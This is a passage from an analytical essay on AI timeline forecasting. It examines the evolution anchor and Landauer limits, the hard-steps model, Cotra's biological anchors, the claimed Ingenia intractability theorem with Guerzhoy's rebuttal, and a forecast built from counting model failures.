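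Energy is a further obstacle. The best AI chips perform roughly three trillion operations per joule. At that rate, 10^41 operations would use some 300 million years of the world's present electricity supply. Chips will improve, but by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. Even if each operation erased only one bit, the rerun would need nearly three years of the world's electricity, and real operations erase many more bits. Physical limits on efficiency would therefore prevent ordinary chips from completing the table's schedule unless people generated far more power.

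The same principle also limits how much computation evolution can have done. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt describe a calculation by Erdil of how many bits could be erased at Landauer's limit using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Over 600 million years, the total is about 10^54. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this bound was too high, since living things use sunlight much less efficiently.

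Possible savings in computation matter more than any of these refinements. If programmers could cut the computation needed to rerun evolution by a factor of 10⁵, the wait at a two-year doubling time would fall from a century to 66 years. A factor of 10¹⁰ would cut it to 33 years, and with a factor of 10²⁵ the training runs of 2026 would already be more than large enough.

### The planets where evolution failed

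All these figures estimate the computation needed to simulate one planet where evolution produced intelligence. If only one in a million such planets does so, a programmer should expect to run the simulation a million times. That adds six orders of magnitude, or 40 years if computing power doubles every two years. In Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, only one planet in 10^1000 produces intelligence, which would add more than 6,000 years.

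In each of these cases, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded, which is an observation selection effect. An attempt here is the whole history of a planet, and people know of one success but not the number of failures, which they need to estimate p.

Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is any evidence about p. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers you belong to. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers.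 That favours tails by a hundred to one before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel.

The Self-Indication Assumption overwhelmingly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. If we start from even odds, it makes this hypothesis 10^1000 times as likely as the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh that factor, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the assumption. The Self-Sampling Assumption leaves the odds unchanged if its reference class contains only intelligent beings, so we would need biological evidence to decide between the hypotheses.

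The evolution of clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems was probably not a fluke, because it happened in several separate lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. The selection effect does not explain these cases, since it guarantees only that our own ancestors acquired every ability that intelligence requires. But all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and none of the other lineages reached human-level intelligence.

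### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter proposed another way to look for hidden luck in 1983. Suppose that intelligence requires n steps in sequence, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On most planets the sequence never finishes. On the lucky ones, the steps fall like n points scattered at random over the habitable period t_h, so the average time of step number m is

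m·t_h/(n + 1)

and the fraction of lucky planets that finish by time t is (t/t_h)^n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period if that period is 5.7 billion years, and the best fit is then four steps. Carter assumed ten billion years, which gives a best fit of one. A long list of hard steps is unlikely on either figure. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson that, with seven steps and 1.1 billion habitable years remaining, only 21% of lucky planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. With a hundred steps, fewer than one in a billion would.

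We can use the timing to limit how many hard steps there were, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how hard they were. Hanson compared the steps to five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among the people who open all five in time, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a hundred each seem to take about a quarter of an hour. Shulman and Bostrom add that the same would be true of a lock that normally takes a million years. They infer from the model that at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, six million years ago. But a single step with odds of a trillion to one against it would multiply the computation needed for the rerun by a trillion.

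Two papers published in 2025 disagree about whether there were any hard steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) surveys eight earlier lists of candidates, all of which include the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*. Biologists usually suspect that such events are improbable because they seem to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues argue that this appearance can mislead. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, or the first to take it may have occupied the niche and kept others from following. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would suspect that the step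 had happened twice.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans evolved late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have refuted it.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that the planet changed slowly but keeps the hard steps. If the waiting periods after earlier steps add up to Δ, during which the next step cannot happen, the last step comes on average at

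(n·t_h + Δ)/(n + 1)

With Δ at 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. Watson's candidates for these steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex (eukaryotic) cells, and humans. He proposes using telescopes to look for oxygen together with gases such as methane in the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Finding this combination would suggest that photosynthesis had evolved there too, which would count against the model.

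That test concerns a step that programmers could skip. Nobody needs to evolve photosynthesis or a eukaryotic cell to build a computer program, so only the last of Watson's steps could increase the computation needed for the rerun. He counts it as unlikely because he sees no reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues doubt that this step was unlikely, since other animals have most of the separate abilities behind human technology, and humans may have driven their closest rivals to extinction. If they are right, 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable upper bound and perhaps a high one, since a simulation could supply oxygen from the start. If human intelligence was a fluke, 10^41 FLOP is not an upper bound, because the rerun could need more computation by any factor.

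### An upper bound or a forecast?

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, objects to the whole comparison. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects strong AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and chips obviously use energy differently, and he sees no reason to think that they use computation similarly. On his account, the date of strong AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge, and forecasters have a graph only for the first of these.

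Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 somebody cited an estimate of about 10^43 operations for evolution as proof that strong AI was far off. He thought the figure absurdly high, because rerunning evolution is what someone with no idea how to design a mind would do, and people were likely to learn something in the meantime. That happened with gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its connections to reduce its errors and is a far more efficient search than blind mutation. He reckons it lowered the estimate by a factor of about 10^10 and expects later discoveries to lower it further.

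Cotra did not use evolution as her central forecast either. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as proof that the computing used to "train" it can produce general intelligence, and she considered six interpretations of what "training" a brain means. She was forecasting transformative AI, which she associates with world economic growth rising from about 3% to about 30% a year. Her estimates assume the methods of 2020.

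| Hypothesis | Basis for the training cost | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood, with a large allowance for less efficient methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Large neural network, tasks of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Large neural network, tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
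| Long horizon | Large neural network, tasks of hours to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

She thus gave a 90% chance that the amount of computation in the evolution estimate, or less, would be enough. Part of her evidence was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP. The animals in evolutionary history performed more than that in a second, yet those alive in the first second were no more capable than tiny jellyfish.

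The best defence of using evolution this way came in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, argued that people will match biology's performance when they match its computing power if biology uses the best method they could find, and sooner if it uses a worse one. This assumes that evolution found nothing that human researchers couldn't. Carl Shulman added that computing had grown by many powers of ten and the number of AI researchers by only a few, so forecasters should focus mostly on computing. Kosoy was not persuaded, because a constant number of researchers can still keep improving the algorithms.

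Yudkowsky objects that nobody knows whether the method proposed as an upper bound would work at all, however much computing it got. The objection is strong against the four hypotheses in Cotra's table that rest on neural networks, since in 2020 nobody had trained one at anything like the required scale. It is weaker against evolution, which has worked at least once. But evolution's bound is too loose to settle whether strong AI is near. It gives a date of about 2090 at the earliest, given plausible rates of spending, so it is mainly evidence against the view that strong AI must wait for a theory of intelligence that may never come.

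Events since 2020 support Yudkowsky's view of how much computing strong AI needs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two or three years, a gain of four- to eightfold by 2026. By Epoch AI's estimate of sixfold a year, the gain is nearly 50,000-fold, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP today achieves what would have taken about 5 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020. That is close to Cotra's short-horizon figure. The resulting systems can do a great deal of skilled work, though they have not produced 30% economic growth. Strong AI now looks unlikely to need anything near 10^38 FLOP, let alone 10^41.

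Cotra has predicted the route to current AI better than Yudkowsky. Developers got to today's systems by training ever larger neural networks with gradient descent, as her main hypotheses assumed. Yudkowsky suspected that scaling up the GPT design unchanged would stall not far beyond GPT-3, the language model of 2020. Nobody has tested exactly that, because developers have since changed the design and the training, but the general approach did not stall. One of the changes was "mixture of experts", in which a network uses only some of its parts for each input. Yudkowsky had mentioned it as the sort of technique that could make Cotra's figures obsolete, and although he doubted that it would succeed, many leading models now use it.

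## A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned in feasible time

Evolution was a blind search, but it kept each improvement and built on it. An exhaustive search has even less to guide it, because it keeps nothing from earlier attempts. Suppose researchers know only that some n-bit program would be a strong AI. All they can do is test every n-bit string. There are 2^n such strings, so each doubling of computing power lets them search programs only one bit longer in the same time.

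*Moore or Less*, a Mind Matters article on why AI cannot keep speeding up, illustrates why exponential growth in computing produces only linear growth in the length of program that researchers can search for. If a computer can search for programs of 100,000 bits in a year, a computer twice as fast can search for programs of 100,001 bits. After forty doublings, it is about a trillion times as fast and can reach 100,040 bits. If speed doubles every two years, those forty extra bits take eighty years.

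No computer could search all programs of 100,000 bits, so the real position is far worse than in the illustration. The number of candidates has more than 30,000 digits. If testing a candidate took a single operation, the 10^26 FLOP of a frontier training run would be enough to test every 86-bit program, and the 10^41 FLOP of Cotra's evolution estimate would be enough for 136 bits, or 17 bytes. Kurzweil's lower figure for the useful information in the human genome is 184 million bits. If computers could search one more bit every two years, they would need about 368 million years to reach that length.

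Yet evolution found that genome with only enough computing to try every possible sequence of 17 bytes. A search that can build on partial success therefore takes far less computing than an exhaustive one. Mind Matters leaves out this difference when it counts neural network training as a search that faster computers barely help. Gradient descent improves all the adjustable numbers in a network at once, so a network with twice as many of them takes about twice as much computing to train on the same data, whereas the number of candidates an exhaustive search has to try would be squared.

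### Levin's universal search

Exhaustive search has a further defect, which is that some candidate programs run for ever. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way round this. His universal search runs all programs side by side and gives each program of length l a share of the time equal to 2^−l, so that short programs get most of it. In round i, every program of length l up to i runs from its beginning for 2^(i−l) steps, and the searcher checks any answer that comes out. If some program of length l takes t steps to produce a correct answer, including the time for the check, the whole search takes fewer than

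4 · 2^l · t

steps, leaving aside the cost of switching between programs. (The bound assumes a coding in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the shares never add up to more than one.)

Levin search is a systematic method in the strict sense, because it is certain to succeed if a suitable program exists and a test can recognise its output. For a problem with endlessly many instances, such as factoring whole numbers, it is also the best possible method in one respect. It is slower than the fastest method only by the factor 2^l, which stays the same however large the number gets. But if the fastest method is a program of 1,000 bits, that factor exceeds 10^301. Knowing a systematic method doesn't help predict when strong AI will arrive if the method needs more computation than the physical world could supply.

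How much anyone can improve on exhaustive search depends on how much structure the problem has. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, conjectures that finding the program with the highest score on a numerical measure of intelligence takes time exponential in the program's length. Its author agreed in the comments that human-level AI might still be feasible, since a problem can be exponentially hard in general but manageable at the size that matters. The post's claim about designing AI was a conjecture, but in 2024 a group of researchers claimed a proof about learning it.

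### The theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that learning human-like AI from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the computing it needs grows faster than any fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2^n, is one example. Even when n is only 100, n³ is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

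Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her co-authors imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. For each situation there is a set B_s of behaviours that people might show in it, which is part of the set B of all possible behaviours. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples (s, b) from a distribution D, which describes what people do in which situations. The task, which the paper calls AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A that satisfies

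Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

when s is a new situation drawn from D. Dr. Ingenia need not succeed every time, only with a probability of at least δ(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random is human-like, so A has to do slightly better than random guessing. Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵏ for some fixed k. For situations of 1,000 bits, an algorithm that beat chance by one in a million would meet the standard with ε(n) = 1/n².

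Unlike real engineers, Dr. Ingenia also has error-free examples and can use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation, which guarantees that a suitable program exists. They reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

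Their proof is a reduction. They show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already had reason to think has none. In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver can draw pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, and knows that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of at most k bits predicts y from x every time.
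- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−γ)), where γ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The extra term in the second case shrinks faster than one over any power of n, so predicting y is practically a coin toss. The solver has to decide which case holds. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, even though the two cases are very different. That means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-hard problems, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

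The reduction works as follows.

1. Suppose that a method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human response, set K equal to k, and let M learn from the pairs.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh pairs and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the learning and testing many times, though only a polynomial number of times, and keep the best program.
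5. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has at least a δ(n) chance of finding a useful one, and enough repetitions make it very unlikely that all fail. If no program of that length can beat a coin toss, M cannot produce one. The procedure therefore gives the right answer nearly every time and runs in polynomial time. Under the usual assumptions, this contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

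They conclude from the theorem that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys", which look human-like in casual use but must go wrong in exponentially many situations. They do not think that having AI learn language, perception and planning separately would avoid the problem, because if the pieces were quick to learn and quick to combine, the result would be a fast method for the whole, which the theorem excludes. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from June 2026, treats the theorem as established and concludes that the Sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. If that were right, exponential trends in computing would hardly affect when strong AI arrives.

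### Which data?

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches engineering science at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof does not support these conclusions. Guerzhoy (2024) argued this in a preprint, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, and the journal that had published the theorem also published his criticism in 2026.

The main objection is that D refers to two different distributions. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In step 2 of the proof, it is whatever distribution the instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which may have nothing to do with people. An engineer who wants human-like AI needs a method that learns human behaviour. Such a method may well fail on arbitrary strings of bits, and if it does, step 2 does not hold and no contradiction follows.

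In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require M to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof can work with that requirement, but AI-by-Learning then becomes the problem of learning any efficiently computable pattern from examples. Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some such patterns are unlearnable. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) summarizes the theorem as a proof that, on standard assumptions, unlearnable patterns exist. The proof does not establish whether human behaviour is one of them.

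Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by putting another task into the proof. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. The proof uses only one mathematical property of D, which is that a computer can generate samples from it in polynomial time. So someone could replace "human-like AI" with "recognising the images in ImageNet", leave every step unchanged, and conclude that ImageNet is intractable. But a neural network learned to classify those images well in 2012. Guerzhoy's simpler example is learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is easy for images of any size but which the same argument would "prove" intractable. This example avoids the possible objections that ImageNet is a finite collection and that the network does not see as people do.

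This objection is decisive against the headline claim. It also defeats the argument from Dr. Ingenia's advantages. Perfect data and a low standard make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to cope with every possible distribution makes it harder, perhaps by far more. The difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's task would be a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one if Dr. Ingenia's were easier overall, but nobody has shown that it is.

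Guerzhoy sees two further obstacles to any proof of this kind. The first is that the proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and nobody has defined "human-like" precisely enough for a reduction. The second is that every practical learning method has inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. No method is best on all conceivable problems, but a method can suit one kind of problem very well. The network that learned ImageNet, for instance, applies the same small feature detectors across the whole image, which suits photographs. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody may ever find the right biases for strong AI, but a proof of impossibility would have to rule them all out.

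### Attempts to repair the proof

In a post on X that Guerzhoy cites, Van Rooij stressed that the proof does not assume a completely arbitrary distribution, because a computer must be able to sample from it efficiently. This condition excludes too little, because a computer can quickly generate strings that no person would write. It can also compute cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to recover it from the output. Such data can be easy to generate but infeasible to learn, and nobody has shown that it resembles human behavior.

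A more promising way to repair the proof is to look for patterns in human behaviour that are hard to learn. People can follow instructions, so perhaps they can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and need pen and paper for long calculations. The algorithm may be much easier to learn if the data include the written steps. Without them, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. Also, people may carry out only algorithms that somebody has already described, in which case a learner could find those descriptions in its data.

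Any repair faces a deeper difficulty: complexity theory classifies families of problems, so a single fixed target cannot be intractable in the theory's sense. If some program generates human behaviour, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a learning method that ignores the data and prints out that program solves AI-by-Learning immediately. Nobody has this method, and people who disagree about when strong AI will arrive disagree about how long it will take to find something like it. A successful repair would have to treat human behaviour as an infinite family of different targets and show that some of them are as hard to learn as arbitrary patterns.

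Children are evidence against that. They learn language and much other behaviour largely from examples, within about twenty years, helped by biases that evolution built into the brain. Dr. Ingenia can use any method, including one with the same biases. Guerzhoy similarly argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable and P ≠ NP, then evolution produced them on Earth only through an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident. But the observation selection effect applies to this argument too. The argument from children avoids the problem because billions of children have succeeded.

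Language models are a more direct check on the practical reading of the theorem. Developers train them on data much like Dr. Ingenia's, in which a stretch of human writing is the situation and the words that follow are the behaviour. Language models usually produce a plausible continuation, even after thousands of words of context, whereas words picked at random almost never form one. Van Rooij and colleagues still argue that existing systems miss even the theorem's low standard. They cite careful tests in which AI systems made errors that people do not make, and they tell anyone who finds an AI very human-like to test it more critically. The errors are real, but a system can make many of them and still beat random guessing by a wide margin, which is all the standard requires.

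Even a sound proof that AI cannot learn to imitate people in feasible time would not rule out strong AI, which has to do cognitive tasks as well as people do but can do them differently. The best chess programs, for example, play moves that no human would find, so they would fail a test of human-likeness.

### One finite problem

The theorem is a worst-case result, since it guarantees that at least one possible distribution is hard. Like most results in complexity theory, it also describes how the required computation grows as n increases without bound. Guerzhoy compares the mistake of applying such a result to a particular case to assuming that every instance of SAT is hard. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies a logical formula. It is NP-hard in general, but formulas whose clauses have only two terms each are easy.

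The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, collects many examples of the gap between theory and practice. It disputes a different argument, which Branwen attributes to the technologist Ramez Naam and others. They reason that most important tasks are NP-hard, so even a very intelligent machine could solve only slightly larger problems than people can and would gain only slightly from doing so. Naam's example is computational chemistry, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times as much computing as it did in the 1950s.

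Branwen replies that people solve NP-hard problems all the time, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A planning program that turned its task into a SAT formula handled 19.89 million variables in 14.5 seconds. An exhaustive search would have had to consider 2^19,890,000 combinations, and each doubling of computing power would have let it handle one more variable.

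Branwen lists several ways round a hardness result, but only some of them work against van Rooij and colleagues. The Ingenia Theorem rules out two of them, using randomised methods that may occasionally give a wrong answer and accepting an approximate solution, because its proof allows for randomised learners and requires them to do only slightly better than chance. *10 quick takes about AGI* is therefore only partly right that complexity results mainly concern "deterministic, fully general solutions". This theorem does concern fully general solutions, but it covers randomised methods as well as deterministic ones. An engineer can still specialise in the kind of data people actually produce, and needs a solution only for situations of the size people actually face.

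Some of Branwen's other replies are weaker. Branwen suggests that thousands or millions of times more computing can overcome steep growth in difficulty. This is true if difficulty grows as n², because a million times the computing then handles problems a thousand times as large. But if each extra bit doubles the work, the same increase handles only 20 more bits. Branwen's examples also come from problems that people had practical reasons to solve, which tend to have structure that programs can exploit. Logicians can write formulas with a few hundred variables that defeat the same kind of program that handled formulas with millions. The size of a problem is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, and success on one NP-hard problem is little evidence about another.

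Branwen's argument is stronger where a machine only has to beat people. Playing perfect Go on boards of any size is intractable as far as we know, yet Go programs defeat the best human players, who don't play perfectly either. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that machines could surpass us just by having better rules of thumb, without solving arbitrary NP problems. The same applies to strong AI, which by definition only has to match people, and people have no efficient general method for NP-hard problems either.

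### Where hardness still matters

Cryptography depends on problems that are hard in practice and on average, as well as in the worst case. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a June post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits that people expected from P = NP while codes stay secure. This combination makes sense because designers of codes deliberately remove any structure that a codebreaker could use. Nobody designed human behaviour to be unlearnable, and language, at least, has been under the opposite pressure, since a language that children could not learn would die out with its speakers.

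Hardness also matters when a task has no upper limit. Small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially, so each extra day of forecast requires measurements more accurate by some constant factor. A machine far more intelligent than any person would face the same growth in errors. This growth limits what AI could eventually do, but it hardly affects when AI will match people, who cannot forecast the weather months ahead either.

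Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that a feasible procedure for producing human-level AI exists, which bears directly on exponential trends. Guerzhoy agrees that its arrival is not inevitable in that sense. But van Rooij and colleagues ask too much when they say that anyone who calls success inevitable must have a proof that the search is tractable. Engineers had no such proof for ImageNet, and the best evidence about whether a network could learn it came from training one.

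The same kind of evidence exists for AI in general. A few years' growth in computing and efficiency took language models from writing passable paragraphs to doing skilled work. Exhaustive search would improve much more slowly, since each doubling of computing adds only one bit to a program that may need many millions. AI progress does look a little like exhaustive search in one respect, which is that Epoch AI's index has risen only linearly despite exponential growth in computing.

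## A forecast from counting an AI system's failed attempts

Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove how hard it is to build human-like AI, while Jingtao Zhan and colleagues tried to measure it in *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025). They counted how many wrong answers AI models give before reaching the right one, estimated how fast that number falls as models grow, and extrapolated to the size at which a model could work without supervision. Using Moore's law to convert sizes into dates, they forecast about 30 more years for mathematics, law and coding, and 70 for general tasks.

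### How an average can be infinite

Zhan and colleagues call their test the Survival Game, after natural selection, which eliminates species that need too many tries. The score is the failure count, the number of wrong attempts before the first right one. The failure count varies from problem to problem, and they define three levels of intelligence by whether its mean and variance are finite.

| Level | Mean | Variance | Decay rate |
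|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | infinite | infinite | 2 or less |
| Capable | finite | infinite | above 2, up to 3 |
| Autonomous | finite | finite | above 3 |

The decay rate describes how quickly long runs of failure become rare. If the chance of exactly x failures follows a power law, roughly proportional to 1/x^α for large x, then the decay rate is α.

A mean can be infinite even though every search ends. Take a large collection of problems in which p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, differs from problem to problem and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each problem has a finite expected number of failures. But for a problem picked at random, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is

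∫₀¹ (1−p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n+1)

The first attempt solves half of the problems, and one problem in a thousand is still unsolved after 999 attempts. The mean failure count is the sum, for every n from 1 upwards, of the chance that a problem is still unsolved after n attempts. This sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. If we stop counting at a thousand failures, the mean is 6.5; at a million it is 13.4, and at a billion 20.3. The decay rate here is exactly 2, the upper edge of the Limited level.

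Computer scientists had seen such searches long before. In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran a program 10,000 times on the same school timetable, with small random differences in the order of its choices. In 80% of the runs, the program found a solution after undoing at most 1,000 choices, but 5% of the runs had not finished after undoing a million, though each would have finished eventually. Across several such problems, Gomes and colleagues estimated exponents that correspond to decay rates between 1.1 and 1.7.

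### Failures counted by rank

Checking a model's attempts one by one takes a lot of work. The models that Zhan and colleagues tested score every possible answer, so the researchers treated the ranking by score as the order in which a model would try the answers. The failure count is then the number of answers ranked above the correct one. For a language model, the possible answers are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a question and the beginning of an answer written by a person, and the failure count is the number of tokens it ranks above the person's next token.

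On handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier was Limited, a basic neural network was Capable, and a network designed for images was nearly Autonomous. On harder tasks, including recognising photographs, searching text and recommending products, every model was Limited. The decay rates were about 1.7 or lower for the best image-search models and below 1 for the recommendation models.

The language models had up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most belonged to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. The models did best at coding, where the largest had almost reached the Capable level. They also came close on competition mathematics but fell far short on elementary school problems. Zhan and colleagues concluded that current models "can hardly perform basic addition and subtraction".

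Larger models generally had higher decay rates. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the decay rates of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters lay near a straight line for coding and factual questions. For other tasks, the trend curved downward at the larger sizes. Zhan and colleagues extended straight lines to a decay rate of 3 and acknowledged that ignoring the curve was optimistic.

| Task | Parameters needed | Wait from 2025 |
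|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law, coding | 10^18 | about 30 years |
| Factual questions, patents, medical and academic papers | 10^21 | about 40 years |
| General English text from the internet | 10^26 | about 70 years |

By their count, 10^26 parameters is about 100,000 times the number of neurons in all human brains. That comparison is exaggerated, because a parameter is more like a connection between neurons than a neuron. Counting connections instead, with Bostrom's figure of 5,000 per neuron, reduces the ratio to 20. Still, the chips needed just to hold such a model in memory would cost about 40 million times what Apple was worth.

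The dates assume that the largest trainable model had 10^12 parameters in 2025 and that this number doubles every 18 months, along with chip performance. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings, or 30 years. Mathematics and coding would then become Autonomous around 2055, and general tasks around 2095.

### The position in late 2026

Less than two years later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The models still had far fewer than 10^18 parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP could train a network with 10^18 parameters on only 17 million tokens, or fewer than 200 books. By comparison, Qwen2.5 learned from 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

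If the forecast meant that advanced mathematics and programming would stay beyond AI until the 2050s, it was wrong. But the Autonomous level requires reliability, and AI systems still fail repeatedly at some tasks. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models 32 attempts at each of many arithmetic problems. The models solved every base-10 addition problem, but on average they left 40% of the base-7 multiplication problems unsolved after 32 attempts. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt and 98% within 32, but it never correctly multiplied base-7 numbers of seven or more digits. Stronger models also fail some tasks on every attempt. In *Bank-World* (2026), which gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, Gemini never fully completed six tasks and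 Claude Opus never fully completed eight.

These results don't establish that the mean failure count is infinite, and no finite number of attempts could, because the next one might succeed. A single problem that a system can never solve makes its mean infinite, however well it does on the others.

Zhan and colleagues allow that humans may also fall short of the Autonomous level in some tasks, but they report no human results. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without proving it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which analyses 3,840 attempts by AI models at mathematical programming puzzles, finds that the models fail more often on puzzles that take the fastest human solvers longer. So AI may well still fall short of the Autonomous level, but strong AI only has to match people, and nobody has shown that people reach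 that level.

### Which step failed

Counting by rank was the biggest problem with the forecast. On ordinary tests, the largest Qwen2.5 model before fine-tuning solves 91.5% of a set of elementary school problems and 62.1% of a set of competition problems. Zhan and colleagues used the same two sets, but by their count the competition problems were easier. This is probably because their elementary test required the final number straight away, whereas on a competition problem the model could see a correct human solution up to each token and had only to guess the next one. In normal use, a model can write out its working before it answers, but it has to continue from any mistakes it makes.

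Ranking also counts good answers as failures. If a model would begin the next step of a proof with "hence" and the human author wrote "so", the model is counted as failing at least once. Zhan and colleagues assumed that the number of failures before any correct answer is proportional to the number before the recorded answer, which would leave the decay rate unchanged, but they said they had not verified this. The assumption is doubtful for prose, where many words may work equally well.

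Ordinary text also contains an endless supply of rare words. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) models how this slows learning. If the frequency of the i-th most common item falls as 1/i^α, a larger sample keeps turning up new rare items. The measured exponent α is about 1 for encyclopedia articles and stories and 1.5 for computer code, which predicts slower improvement on prose than on code. This may partly explain why Zhan and colleagues arrived at 10^26 parameters for general text and only 10^18 for coding. If so, the larger figure partly measures how varied people's vocabulary is.

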